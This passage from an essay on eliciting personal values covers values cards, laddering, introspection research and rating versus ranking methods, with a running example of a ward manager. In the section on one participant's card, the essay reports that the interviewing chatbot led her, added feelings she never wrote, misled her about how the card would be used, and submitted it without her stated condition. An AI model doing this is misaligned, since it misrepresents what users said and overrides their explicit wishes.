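Edelman's filter sorts attentional policies by why people adopt them. Some are instrumental, as when a driver watches the road to avoid crashing or an employee speaks carefully because his boss fires anyone who doesn't. Someone who has begun to confide in his friends may come to see honesty as part of what a good friendship is, and Edelman calls that policy constitutive. In an earlier draft, Edelman (2021) pictures the reasons for an instrumental policy as a chain, in which careless speech annoys the boss and the annoyed boss fires the employee. The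 reasons for a constitutive policy spread out like a star, so the person would keep the policy even if one of them turned out to be false.

Edelman suggests several questions for telling the two apart:

- Why is it wise to attend to this here? A few reasons that all lead to one result suggest an instrumental policy.
- What if the benefits disappeared, or you could get them without the effort? The careful employee would happily think about something else.
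- Would you let a clone do it for you? The driver would, but the friend would want to do his own confiding.
- While you do it, do you keep checking whether it is working? People with an instrumental policy tend to.

He reports that the answers almost always agree, but gives no figures.

These questions favour values about how a person acts over values about what happens to other people. Ruth's best reason for a full report was that it might save the next patient. That reason leads to one result, patient safety, and she would be delighted if a clone or a machine achieved it for her. By Edelman's questions, her attention to patient safety would therefore count as instrumental, even if it matters to her more than anything else on the ward. The same would apply to a campaigner for clean water, who would love to wake up and find the work done. When a criterion fails the filter, the interviewer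 should ask what result it serves and record that result as a possible value.

### What "honesty" splits into

On this account, "honesty" is shorthand for what a person attends to when trying to be honest. Edelman describes one person who attends to what he feels about each subject and lets it show, and another who watches for false impressions his listener might form and corrects them. Both could say "I value honesty", but they would look for different things in the same conversation.

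Klingefjord and colleagues record each value on a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Three of their cards might all be called honesty. Someone with "Epistemic Humility" looks for doubts about her claims and the limits of her evidence. Someone with "Honest Exchange" notices how others could misread her words and looks for details that give a complete account. Someone with "Embodied Authenticity" attends to whether her words feel true as she says them, even when speaking is risky.

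Ruth's report would satisfy "Epistemic Humility" because it made no claim beyond her evidence. It would fail "Honest Exchange" because most readers would conclude that the ward had been too busy to do the check. Whether it fits "Embodied Authenticity" depends on how she felt as she typed it.

### The interview

Klingefjord and his colleagues built their interview to gather values for AI systems, so it opens with a question about what ChatGPT should consider when answering a difficult message. Participants chose one of three messages: one about a Christian girl considering an abortion, one about a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and one asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked follow-up questions.

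People usually answer the opening question with a goal, a rule or a slogan. The chatbot has four strategies for getting from that answer to what they attend to.

| Strategy | When the chatbot uses it | How it might sound with Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | Usually at the start | "When you decide to be honest at work, what do you look for?" |
| The good behind a rule | When someone offers a rule or slogan | "You say errors must always go in the report. What good does that rule protect?" |
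| Personal history | When someone can't answer directly | "Tell me about a time you were honest with a family. What were you paying attention to?" |
| Role models | When someone can't think of a story | "Whose honesty do you admire? What would she have looked for in this report?" |

Ruth's answers differ in how much they show about her. Her account of a role model is a guess about what someone else attends to, and shows at most what she admires. When she says what she generally looks for, she may be describing how she would like to be. A story about a particular day gives the interviewer details to question and perhaps check. Someone who wants to know whether a value is in use should therefore ask for personal history early, even though the chatbot usually begins with similar choices.

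Once the chatbot has several criteria, it is instructed to check that they are constitutive for the participant and not just instrumental. The software then turns them into a card, which she can edit until she is satisfied.

Before showing anyone a new card, the software searches for an existing card with much the same list. If it finds one, the participant sees that card and says how well it represents her. The trial ended with 85 distinct cards for 500 people. Of the participants the team later asked about this merging, 95% felt that the shared card represented them well. Sharing cards makes sense when the aim is to find values that people have in common. An interviewer who wants to understand one person should write the card from that person's own words, because she may accept a near match out of politeness and lose the detail that set her apart.

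### What the trial found

The team recruited 500 Americans online to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants reached a card, including some who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented.

The team also tested whether people who began with slogans were less satisfied with the results. They had a language model rate how ideological each person's first message was, from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with answers to the question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" They found no correlation.

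This is encouraging, because a participant with a fixed political message might have felt that the chatbot was trying to talk her out of it. But nearly everyone agreed, so there was little variation in the answers that could correlate with the rating. The survey question also covered the values participants had voted for, including other people's. And the rating measured political talking points, judgements about how others should live, and attempts to persuade, so someone who wrote the platitude "ChatGPT should be kind and honest" would probably have scored low. The result therefore applies to slogans, and it remains unclear whether the interview works for people who start with a platitude.

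For comparison, the team ran two studies of 300 people each on Pol.is, a website where participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The interview scored higher on every question about whether people felt represented and trusted the process. But 15 minutes of personal attention could have this effect whatever the chatbot asked about. A better comparison would have been a chatbot that asked people for their reasons, or chatted with them about their values, and then wrote a card in the same format.

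Participants also looked at cards from all three conversations and picked those they thought would be wise to apply in the one they had chosen. They picked 38.2% of the cards from their own topic and 38.3% of the cards from other topics. Klingefjord and his colleagues conclude that the cards generalise to new situations. But if a card about the rioters' weapons seems just as suitable for a girl considering an abortion, it may be too vague to guide either case. The software showed each person the cards closest to her own, which would also make cards from other topics seem to fit. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

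### One participant's card

Klingefjord and his colleagues published the full conversation with the participant whose first message had the highest rating for ideology. She wrote that the Christian girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred, and that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot asked for a personal story, and she replied with a commandment. It then asked about a hard decision in which her faith had guided her, and she said she had once thought she was pregnant. She was a Christian at the time and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and "more concerned about myself".

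When the chatbot asked what stood out in hindsight, she gave an answer much more specific than a slogan. She said that she had matured in her faith, was no longer pro-choice, and now thought about how others would feel. She remembered how scared and worried she had been, and that she had not fully considered the outcome. A card based on this answer might have listed things to look for, such as fear that is hurrying a decision, other people the decision affects, and consequences the girl has not thought through. Readers on either side of the abortion debate could use such a card.

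The chatbot then began suggesting answers. It asked whether these elements helped her find the right path, and she said they would if she remembered to look to the Bible. It asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", is an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. It lists situations where those beliefs guide decisions, feelings of "loyalty and blessing", actions that fit the beliefs, and consequences of not following them.

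The card restates her opening slogan in vaguer terms. It leaves out murder and abortion, which makes it less divisive, but it keeps the instruction to do as one's religion says. A reader who attends to "actions that align" with someone's beliefs still has to find out which actions those are. The card also omits her fear, the other people and the unconsidered outcome. She wrote nothing about loyalty or blessing, so the chatbot must have added those feelings.

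The chatbot also never really checked for instrumental criteria. When it asked whether the Bible made her more confident, it invited her to give an instrumental reason for reading it. It could have asked whether she would still consult the Bible if doing so left her less sure of herself. It also didn't elicit a choice she had made by this value. The one decision she described was hypothetical, and she said she would have gone against what she now believes.

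Her endorsement was also conditional. She answered "Yes exactly", then added that the card should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users, although the project aimed to combine people's cards into a guide for a model that many people would use. She said no, and when the chatbot tried again, she said "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and submitted the card without that condition.

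We can't tell from one conversation how often this happens, and the team chose a hard case. Other participants produced criteria much more specific than "respect authority" or "tradition". One was whether ChatGPT could help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience to give her some perspective. But the published conversation shows that a participant can end up with a card, approve it and be counted as a success even though the card adds little to what she said at the start.

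### What the trial left untested

The trial did not test whether cards predict choices, such as whether people with the "Honest Exchange" card correct misunderstandings more often than people without it. The trial report also doesn't cover whether someone would get a similar card if they repeated the interview a month later or had a different interviewer.

Klingefjord and his colleagues argue that cards are harder to fake than slogans, because only people who have lived by a value know what it leads them to attend to. This is plausible, since someone who has never broken bad news to a family is unlikely to know what to watch for. But an observant person could learn it from colleagues or a good novel. The participants were also saying what a chatbot should consider, and people may give advice they do not follow.

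In his 2021 drafts, Edelman suggests ways to check whether people attend to what they say they do. If someone says she looks for chances to be vulnerable, she should be able to list some recent ones, including some she passed up. She should also know when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman, for example, doesn't try to be vulnerable when he gives directions to a stranger. An observer could also put her in a situation where the policy does apply and see which options she comes up with.

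The options a person considered can also show which of several criteria led to a choice. Edelman imagines Janet, who takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com and says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If that belief guided her search, she should have considered many ways of taking responsibility, and if she was desperate to feed her children, she would have looked at any job that paid. Asking what options she considered is useful, though a short list may only show that she had few to choose from.

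*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) tests the predictions of a different method, in which people play a role-playing game and a language model infers their privacy values. A few days later, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer outside a café to get half off their next purchase, and the researchers compared the answers with the model's predictions. Values cards could be tested the same way, although someone who says she would ignore the code might still scan it when standing outside the café.

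### Whether people can report how they chose

All these interviews depend on people being able to say what they attended to. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who later ran the poster experiment, argued that people are largely unaware of what produces their choices. They thought that people explaining a choice mostly work out a plausible cause afterwards, as an onlooker would. If so, Ruth's account of what she was looking for might only reflect what people in general expect an honest manager to look for.

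To test this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave each participant 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, with nine attributes listed for each option. The homes' attributes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers then fitted mathematical models to the choices to estimate how much weight each person had given each attribute.

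Suppose a woman choosing between homes gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. One home scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, for a weighted total of 0.715. Another scores 0.4 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, for a total of 0.48. She should choose the first home, and researchers can estimate her weights fairly well from 100 such choices. Afterwards, participants said how much they had cared about each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the estimated weights.

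The reports were often accurate. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people in the home studies had chosen by a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. The 147 decision scientists asked to predict the result for homes guessed 0.44 on average, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

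Participants could have inferred their weights by looking back over their own choices, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights correctly. The observers did fairly well, but their average correlations were lower than the participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants evidently knew something beyond the choices themselves. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge probably came from introspection, though they can't rule out that participants drew on memories of earlier choices or on private theories about themselves.

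These experiments are good evidence against the broad claim that people cannot report why they chose, but they offer less support for interviewing Ruth about a report from last month. The experimenters told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, asked them about it right after the last choice, and gave them a list of everything that could have mattered. Ruth had no such list, and some answers would make her look better than others. Morris and his colleagues warn that people may be less accurate about social choices, because they may not want to notice or admit their biases.

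Accuracy also varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured explained why. People who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate. An interviewer therefore shouldn't trust Ruth's account more because she sounds self-aware.

The interviewer can copy some of the conditions that seem to have helped. If possible, she should ask within a day or two of the choice. After Ruth has answered in her own words, the interviewer can show her a list of things that might have mattered and ask how much she cared about each. The list could include the patient's family, the nurse's job, the truth of each sentence and how the report would make Ruth look. It should come second because it could suggest answers to her.

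Even an accurate report of what a person attended to can miss a value that has become a habit. Someone who never thinks of lying to a patient doesn't look for honest things to say, so if an interviewer asks what she was attending to, she may mention only the patient's comfort. It helps to describe a dishonest option and ask whether she had considered it.

### Interviewing Ruth

Suppose the interviewer sees Ruth two days after Ruth filed the report. Without mentioning honesty, the interviewer asks what Ruth was checking for as she wrote. "That nothing in it was untrue," Ruth says. "And I kept picturing the nurse reading it."

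The interviewer asks Ruth which wordings she tried and dropped. She had written that the nurse decided to skip the check, but took it out. She tried "staff were under pressure" and thought it sounded like an excuse. The versions she remembers all differ in how they treat the nurse. None of them came from wondering how the patient's family or the next ward manager would interpret the report.

Next, the interviewer asks for a time when Ruth told someone an unwelcome truth they would otherwise never have discovered. Ruth remembers telling a patient's son that his father's scan had gone missing for a week. The son had decided his father was worse because the family had brought him in too late. "You can see it in people's faces when they've settled on the wrong story," she says. "I couldn't let him go home with that one."

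When the interviewer asks when she wouldn't do this, Ruth answers at once. She waits if a family has just had bad news, because they won't take anything in. She also goes easier on her own staff when they are upset. By Edelman's standard, this is a good sign, because she knows when her policy applies and when something else comes first.

To see whether the policy is instrumental, the interviewer asks Ruth to suppose that nobody would ever have complained and that the hospital's family liaison officer could have explained about the scan just as clearly. Asked whether she would then have been glad to leave it to the officer, Ruth says, "No. I'd looked after him all week. It would have felt like hiding."

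The interviewer drafts a card called "Setting people straight" and reads it to Ruth. The card lists what Ruth looks for: signs that a family has settled on the wrong explanation, facts the family wouldn't know to ask about, and a moment when they can take those facts in. The interviewer has also added a line about being open with everyone. Ruth asks her to remove it because she isn't open with everyone, and this report was an example of that.

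The card describes something much narrower than "honesty is what matters most to me". Ruth looks for false impressions when she talks to a family in person, but when she writes a report she looks for false sentences and thinks about her staff. If that is right, we would expect her to keep correcting families in person while writing reports on staff errors that are accurate but misleading. She may also change how she writes reports once someone points out that they can give a family a false impression.

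The interviewer might be wrong, since Ruth chose the story about the scan and had reason to choose one that reflects well on her. But the card implies a prediction that her original statement did not. If Ruth plainly states what her staff did in her next few reports without being prompted, the card describes her honesty too narrowly.

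## Asking through stories, images and repeated why-questions

Ruth could say what she had been checking for because she remembered writing the report and was willing to discuss it as her own. Other people get stuck on such questions, or can tell which answers would make them look good. An interviewer can instead show them a story or a picture and let them respond before anyone names a value. If there is a specific choice to discuss, the interviewer can also ask why it mattered, then why that reason mattered, and so on until the person has no further answer. Market researchers call this laddering.

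### Stories and photographs of forests

Economists often measure how much people value a forest by asking what they would pay to protect it. Some people refuse to name a price, and others name sums they could never pay. Satterfield (2001, *In Search of Value Literacy*) thought the questions were at fault. She argued that people had plenty to say about why nature matters, but that a belief such as "this forest is sacred" can sound flaky in reply to a formal question and is easier to express in a story.

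She divided 175 people, recruited through a student newspaper, into seven groups and gave each group a different written task. Four groups read a one-page story about the logging dispute in the Pacific Northwest and wrote down what they felt and why. The story was either for or against logging, and its tone was either subtle or highly emotional. A fifth group had to settle a conflict over a rare pine whose bark contained a drug that sent half of lymphoma and leukaemia patients into remission. Harvesting the pine would wipe it out. The last two groups saw a photograph of someone standing either in a mossy old forest or on a slope that loggers had cleared. They wrote a story about what the person was thinking, how they came to be there and what they would do next.

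Satterfield took 25 kinds of value, including beauty, jobs and the rights of nature, from a book by the philosopher Holmes Rolston. She and a graduate student separately matched participants' phrases to this list. They agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and Satterfield settled the disagreements. Each kind of value counted once per person, however often that person mentioned it.

| Task | People | Kinds of value per person | Kinds of value in the whole group |
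|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle story against logging | 15 | 3.20 | 19 |
| Photograph of old forest | 32 | 3.16 | 18 |
| Emotional story for logging | 14 | 2.57 | 13 |
| Emotional story against logging | 15 | 2.20 | 13 |
| Photograph of cleared slope | 35 | 2.06 | 18 |
| Conflict over the pine | 48 | 1.98 | 9 |
| Subtle story for logging | 16 | 1.94 | 12 |

The photograph of the old forest brought out the values that Satterfield thought surveys miss. Of the 32 people who saw it, 25 wrote something spiritual or philosophical. One imagined a newly divorced woman learning patience from a tree. None of the 48 people who dealt with the pine wrote anything spiritual or philosophical. Across all seven tasks, jobs and the commercial value of resources made up only about 5 per cent of the values people mentioned, though Satterfield notes that most participants were young and had little life experience.

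She did not ask any group a direct question, such as "Why do forests matter to you?", so we can't tell from her figures how much more the stories and pictures drew out than one would have. She does cite Shanahan and colleagues, who compared ordinary survey items with people's reactions to how a story ended and concluded that the two can measure different things.

The pictures also suggested ideas to people. Thirteen of the 35 people who saw the cleared slope wrote about using forests without damaging them, compared with one of those who saw the old forest. Thirteen people who saw the old forest mentioned nature's long history, compared with three who saw the slope. If each group had seen the other's photograph, it would probably have expressed many of the other's values. A person's response to one picture can therefore show an interviewer what she can put into words, but it is a poor guide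 to what matters most to her.

Satterfield advises using emotionally subtle, uncontroversial material to get people thinking broadly. Her figures hardly support the advice about emotion. People who read the emotional stories mentioned 2.38 kinds of value on average, against 2.55 for the subtle ones, and she found no systematic effect of tone. The evidence for avoiding controversy is somewhat stronger, since the three least productive tasks all touched on a current dispute. But the emotional story in favour of logging was the third most productive task, and it was surely controversial on that campus.

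An answer that expresses fewer values can also be more useful than a page about awe if the interviewer wants to know what someone would do. Of the 48 people who considered the pine, 34 discussed how to weigh the rights of humans against those of nature, and many proposed bargains, such as cutting some younger trees while nurseries grew more. But when a controversy is familiar, people may repeat the position they always take.

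### A picture for Ruth

The interviewer should avoid using a famous case of a nurse prosecuted over a fatal error, because Ruth has probably argued about it before. The interviewer could instead show Ruth a photograph of a woman in uniform, alone at night at a desk with a form on it, and ask the questions Satterfield asked about the forest.

Suppose Ruth writes that the woman has been staring at the same line for ten minutes. When the woman was a student, a ward sister read out her mistake in front of everyone, "and she didn't own up to anything for a year after that". She will finish the form, go home, and ring the nurse in the morning.

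Ruth never mentions honesty in her story. The story suggests that she minds a great deal when people are shamed for their mistakes, which she left out when asked what she valued. This is uncertain, because the method assumes that people put themselves in the place of the person in the picture, and Ruth may have taken the ward sister from a television drama. The interviewer should ask whether she thinks the woman is handling the form well, and whether anything like this ever happened to her. If it did, they can then discuss what she did that year.

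Satterfield admits that such material describes values without showing what they mean for a decision. A forest manager who reads about awe still doesn't know which trees to leave standing. Similarly, Ruth's story doesn't show what she thinks belongs on the form.

### Building a ladder

Laddering starts from the decision. Dennis Hinkle devised it for a doctoral dissertation in 1965, according to The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering*. He wanted to find the most abstract ideas through which a person makes sense of the world, and argued that these resist change more than others. Marketing researchers later used the technique to find out why people buy things, and Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, set out how to run the interview. With small changes, it works for a decision like Ruth's:

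1. Ask the person to compare options and say how they differ. In a product study, the interviewer might name three brands and ask how two of them are alike and unlike the third.
2. Ask which side of that difference she prefers.
3. Ask why that is important to her, and then ask the same about her answer.
4. If she gets stuck, return to a particular occasion, or ask what would have been wrong with the other option.
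5. When she has no further reason to give, stop. Start again from another difference, and come back later if the first ladder seems unfinished.

The answers should move from features of the option, through their consequences, to a value. One man told an interviewer that he liked a full-bodied wine cooler after work. It filled him up, so he drank less and didn't fall asleep early, which let him talk to his wife once the children were in bed. His chain of answers, or ladder, ended at a good family life. Reynolds and Gutman allow 60 to 75 minutes for an interview and say that about three-quarters of people produce two or three ladders.

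Ruth's interviewer already has a difference to start from. Ruth remembers dropping a sentence that said the nurse had decided to skip the check, and writing instead that the check "did not take place". Asked why she preferred the second wording, and then why each answer mattered, she climbs like this:

1. "It doesn't point at anyone."
2. "If it did, she'd be in front of a disciplinary panel within the week."
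3. "The others would see that, and they'd keep their own mistakes to themselves."
4. "Then I'd only find out about an error once it had hurt somebody."
5. "I can't run a ward where people hide things from me. We have to be honest with each other."
6. "It just matters. Honesty is what matters most to me."

Ruth got stuck after her first answer and said she just hadn't liked the other version. When the interviewer asked what would have happened if she had left it in, Ruth thought of the panel.

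### What to keep from a ladder

Ruth has ended with the same sentence she began with when people asked about her values. Ladders normally end in abstract words because each question calls for a more general answer than the last, and people use platitudes to name the most general things they care about. In Reynolds and Gutman's worked example, seven features of wine coolers lead to only four values: accomplishment, family, belonging and self-esteem.

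An interviewer who writes down only the top word has therefore learned almost nothing. Another of Reynolds and Gutman's respondents, who managed the family budget, bought small bottles because large ones got warm before they were finished, and throwing drink away wasted money. That ladder also ends in "family", but it would lead to different choices from the husband's. If a large bottle cost the same as a small one, this respondent might stop caring about the size, while the husband would still want to be awake at ten o'clock.

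Ruth's chain of answers shows that by "honesty" she means, at least here, that her staff tell her things. She left the nurse's decision out of her report for the sake of that kind of honesty. Someone who heard only her top answer would wrongly expect her to write a full report next time.

The chain also shows where her choice might change. If the hospital promised not to discipline staff for errors they admitted, the second answer would no longer hold, and Ruth should be willing to put the sentence about the nurse's decision back in. The interviewer can ask whether she would. If not, she had another reason for leaving it out that the ladder missed. The third answer is a belief about her staff, and it may be wrong. They might trust her more if they saw her write plainly about an error and then defend the nurse at the panel.

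### Whether the ladder was there before the interview

Asking "Why is that important to you?" assumes that a person's goals run upwards, with each serving a higher one. Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002) tested this in *Means-End Relations*. They used repeated why-questions (laddering) to interview 20 Dutch students about their choice of future employer, and picked out 11 common answers, such as "be motivated" and "feel fine". In a questionnaire, they then asked other students about every pair of answers: whether A led to B and, separately, whether B led to A.

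If goals form a ladder, a student who thinks goal A leads to goal B should usually deny that B leads to A. Van Rekom and Wierenga analysed 126 students' answers and found the opposite on average. When a student thought A led to B, the odds that they also thought B led to A were more than three times higher, even allowing for how readily each student said yes. About a third of the students did lean towards one-way links. Employees at a software company also tended overall to see links as running both ways.

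A goal's height on the map drawn from the ladders was also almost unrelated to how important students said it was (a correlation of −0.09). The number of links a goal had with other goals correlated much more strongly with its importance (0.74), though with only 11 goals both figures are rough. This counts against treating the last answer as the deepest one. Ruth may think that openness and trust lead to each other, in which case the order of her answers depends on where the interviewer started.

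Tick-box questionnaires may be a poor test of what happens in a good conversation. Researchers distinguish "soft" laddering, in which people talk freely, from "hard" laddering, which makes them follow one ladder at a time and give a more abstract answer at each step. CGIAR's *User guide to means-end chain analysis*, for agricultural researchers, warns that hard laddering captures fewer of people's own categories. Phillips and Reynolds (2009), in *A hard look at hard laddering*, defend the method by asking whether studies that cast doubt on the hierarchy had broken its basic assumptions, but they also think both versions need more validation.

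People are still under pressure to produce a reason in a freer conversation. Van Rekom and Wierenga cite critics who say that interviewers push people up a hierarchy, and the transcripts that Reynolds and Gutman print as good examples show how this can happen. One respondent saw no benefit in a drink being fizzy and had "no particular reason" for liking it. The interviewer stayed silent. The respondent then thought of refreshment, and later described the drink as a reward for finishing a chore, which the researchers recorded as the value of accomplishment. Another respondent drank wine coolers at a friend's parties "just because they have them". Asked why the friends served them, the respondent guessed that they wanted to impress people, and that this was "probably" about self-esteem. That ladder ends in the respondent's guess about what the friends value.

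Both respondents may have found something true. But asking for reasons always risks producing invented ones, and the risk grows with each question because every answer moves further from anything the person can remember. Van Rekom and Wierenga suspect that the upper part of a ladder may be partly a product of the interview, but they still recommend laddering for finding links between ideas. In Ruth's case, the panel and her staff's silence are more reliable evidence than anything she said afterwards.

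Omissions from a ladder are also hard to interpret. Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, used the method with 31 banana farmers in Uganda and concluded that something can matter to a person who never mentions it. They imagine farmers who say that using less pesticide saves money but don't mention health. These farmers might not care about health, might not know that pesticides can harm it, or might farm organically and never think about pesticides. Ruth's ladder leaves out the patient's family, perhaps because she didn't realise that families can ask to read the report.

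Kilwinger and van Dam also found that results for a group depend on how researchers sort the answers and whether they count people or mentions, and that there is no standard way to do either. Reynolds and Gutman point out that combining ladders can even produce a chain that no single person gave. Someone studying only Ruth can avoid this by keeping the ladder in her own words. Building another ladder from a different report a few weeks later would help show whether she says the same things again. Reynolds and Gutman recommend checking whether two people sort the answers the same way, but that wouldn't show whether Ruth's answers are stable.

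### When to use a story and when a ladder

A story suits someone who is guarded, or who cares about something that sounds strange when stated outright. It is also useful before the interviewer knows which values are involved, because a why-question can only follow up what the person has already mentioned. For example, shame came up through Ruth's picture but not through the repeated why-questions.

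The story has failed if it only describes the picture or argues one side of a public debate. A heroine who does everything right is also a bad sign, because Ruth could write about a brave, truthful manager as easily as she could say "honesty". If Ruth says afterwards that she would never behave like the woman at the desk, the interviewer has learned about a character rather than about Ruth.

Laddering needs a real choice and a person who can tolerate being questioned about it. The Association for Qualitative Research warns in its glossary entry *Laddering* that the technique can be very intrusive and stressful. Reynolds and Gutman suggest asking a sensitive question in terms of other people, or leaving it and returning later. They also mention that the interviewer can confess something personal, "typically fabricated", to put the respondent at ease, but they call this the most dangerous option.

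People who want the why-questions to stop often show it indirectly, by rephrasing their last answer, changing the subject or criticising the interview. The interviewer should also be wary when someone jumps straight from a choice to a grand word, begins answers with "I guess", or reasons in a circle. If Ruth says that openness matters because it builds trust, and that trust matters because it makes people open, asking "why?" again won't get any further. The interviewer can return to the disciplinary panel and ask what happened the last time a nurse had to face one.

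## Making people choose between values

Ruth's ladder showed that she cared about the nurse's job and about hearing of errors early, but not how much honesty she would give up for either. She may never have worked this out. To find out, an interviewer has to give her choices in which she can't have everything. Some methods have her rank her values, and others have her weigh specific amounts she might gain or lose.

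### Ratings, and what centring repairs

Suppose the interviewer asks Ruth to rate five values from 1 to 7. She gives 7 to honesty, kindness to patients and loyalty to her staff, and 6 to fairness and efficiency. Giving one value a 7 doesn't require her to rate another lower. Rating scales encourage platitudes because people can rate everything good as very important without saying what they would give up for it.

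Most people answer much as Ruth does. In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere had 202 Western Australians rate Schwartz's values from −1 to 7. Eight of the ten averages were above the middle of the scale, and four of them were 4.36.

Schwartz's correction, known as centring, subtracts Ruth's average of 6.6 from each of her ratings, so honesty, kindness and loyalty each get +0.4, and fairness and efficiency each get −0.6. This removes the inflation, because centred scores always add up to zero, so nobody can score high on everything. But the ties remain, because subtracting the same amount from every rating can't change the order of one person's values or the gaps between them. Centring only helps when researchers compare Ruth with other people.

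Lee and her co-authors asked how often people did twenty everyday things, two for each of ten values, which gave 200 possible correlations between a value and an act. With raw ratings, 111 were statistically significant, but 86 of those linked a value to an act meant to express a different one, because people who rated one value highly tended to rate the others highly too. After the researchers controlled for each person's averages, only 20 of these mismatched links remained, compared with about nine expected by chance.

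Centring also discards a person's average rating, so a colleague who rates the same five values 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 gets the same centred scores as Ruth. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that such a person may not care much about any of these values as guiding principles, while someone with high ratings may be more guided by values in general. If they are right, Ruth's high average could partly reflect how much values guide her. *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values* tested centring on simulated data. Centring usually gave more accurate scores when something such as a response style had affected all the ratings, but not when the values really did rise and fall together. Researchers seldom know which is the case, so the article offers no general advice.

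### Rankings

Rokeach avoided the problem by asking people to rank his values in lists of eighteen. Ruth can't put three values first, so she has to decide whether honesty comes before kindness.

In 1980 the General Social Survey, a large American survey, asked some parents to rate thirteen qualities in a child, such as honesty, good manners and curiosity. Other parents chose the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. Alwin and Krosnick compared the results in *The measurement of values in surveys*. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, an unpublished account of the experiment, reports that the average order was almost the same either way (a rank correlation of 0.97), with honesty first in both. A researcher who wants to know what a whole population values most could therefore use ratings, which are easier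 for respondents.

In the rankings, parents who favoured independence of mind put less weight on obedience and good manners, but in the ratings the two went together, with a correlation of 0.68 between the underlying factors. The paper attributes this to some parents rating everything high while others don't, which makes all thirteen qualities appear to go together. Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion accounted for 44 per cent of the differences between them on this dimension in the rankings, but 27 per cent in the ratings.

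Ranking creates false patterns, because one value can move up only if another moves down. Even if people ranked five values at random, the ranks of any two would correlate at −0.25 on average. Some of the apparent conflict between independence and obedience could come from this. A ranking also doesn't show how much more one value matters to someone than another. Ruth might put honesty just ahead of kindness and both far ahead of efficiency, but her ranks would still be 1, 2 and 3.

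People may also rate values the same because they care about them equally. In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) had the same people rank and rate 42 values, give their opinions on 30 controversial issues, and judge the ethics of 74 acts. They tested 36 expected links between values and these answers, including 18 between valuing honesty and judging dishonest acts. Overall, the ratings predicted the answers better than the rankings did. This advantage appeared among people who had made few or moderate distinctions in their ratings. If those people had simply been too lazy to choose between values, making them choose should have improved the predictions. Perhaps they cared about several values equally, and ranking them added meaningless distinctions.

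This result doesn't contradict the survey of parents, because one study predicted people's values from their backgrounds and the other predicted their opinions from their values. Neither study measured behavior. The result means that the interviewer should let Ruth say that two values matter equally to her, as long as she has first tried to choose between them.

Ranking 42 values is also difficult. *Review of Best-Worst Scaling Method* reports that people often have trouble ranking more than seven items, and that their rankings of long lists tend to change when they repeat the task.

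### Best-worst choices

Best-worst scaling, which Louviere helped to develop, divides the ranking into small decisions. The person sees a few values at a time and picks the most and the least important. A value's score is the number of times she picked it as most important minus the number of times she picked it as least important, all divided by the number of times it appeared. If honesty appears five times and Ruth picks it as most important three times and least important once, it scores 0.4.

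Lee and her co-authors gave 404 people a version with eleven sets. Benevolence came first and power last, as they had among the people who rated the values. The four values that had tied in the ratings now scored 0.18, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.06, so two still tied. The questionnaire also took 12 minutes less than the one with ratings. But it predicted self-reported behaviour only about as well as centred ratings. It left 28 mismatched links and centring left 20, though its sample was twice as large and so more likely to reveal weak links. Researchers who already have ratings may therefore gain little accuracy by repeating the survey with this version.

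Best-worst scores look more precise than they are. Suppose Ruth sees her five values in every possible set of three, and her choices always follow the order honesty, kindness, loyalty, fairness, efficiency. Her scores will be 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. The even spacing comes from the way the sets are built, and she would get the same scores if she only slightly preferred honesty to kindness but always chose it. The spacing changes only when her choices are inconsistent. The scores therefore show how consistently she prefers one value to another, which is related to, but different from, how much more she cares about it.

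Sawtooth Software's *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?* gives an example of how much best-worst choices can exaggerate differences. People compared the known populations of nine European countries. Their best-worst choices put all nine in the right order, but implied that Germany has 9.2 times as many people as the Netherlands, when it has about 4.8 times as many. Ratings out of ten implied only twice as many. Sawtooth Software sells tools for best-worst scaling, but the exaggerated ratio doesn't make the method look good. Some of the error may come from what respondents believed about the countries.

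It also matters which values are grouped into one option. In the questionnaire from Western Australia, "honest" shared a line with "helpful" and "forgiving", so Ruth could choose that line every time without deciding between telling a patient the truth and being kind to him. *Testing and extending Schwartz refined value theory using a best-worst scaling approach* (Lee, Sneddon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a best-worst questionnaire for Schwartz's 19 narrower values. An interviewer studying one person can write the options herself and list honesty separately.

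### Swing weighting

Even with a perfect ranking of Ruth's values, the interviewer wouldn't know what she will do when being a little more honest means being much less kind. Analysts who help organisations with complicated decisions face the same problem when they compare, for example, the cost of a bridge with its safety. In swing weighting, one of their methods, people compare particular changes instead of values in general.

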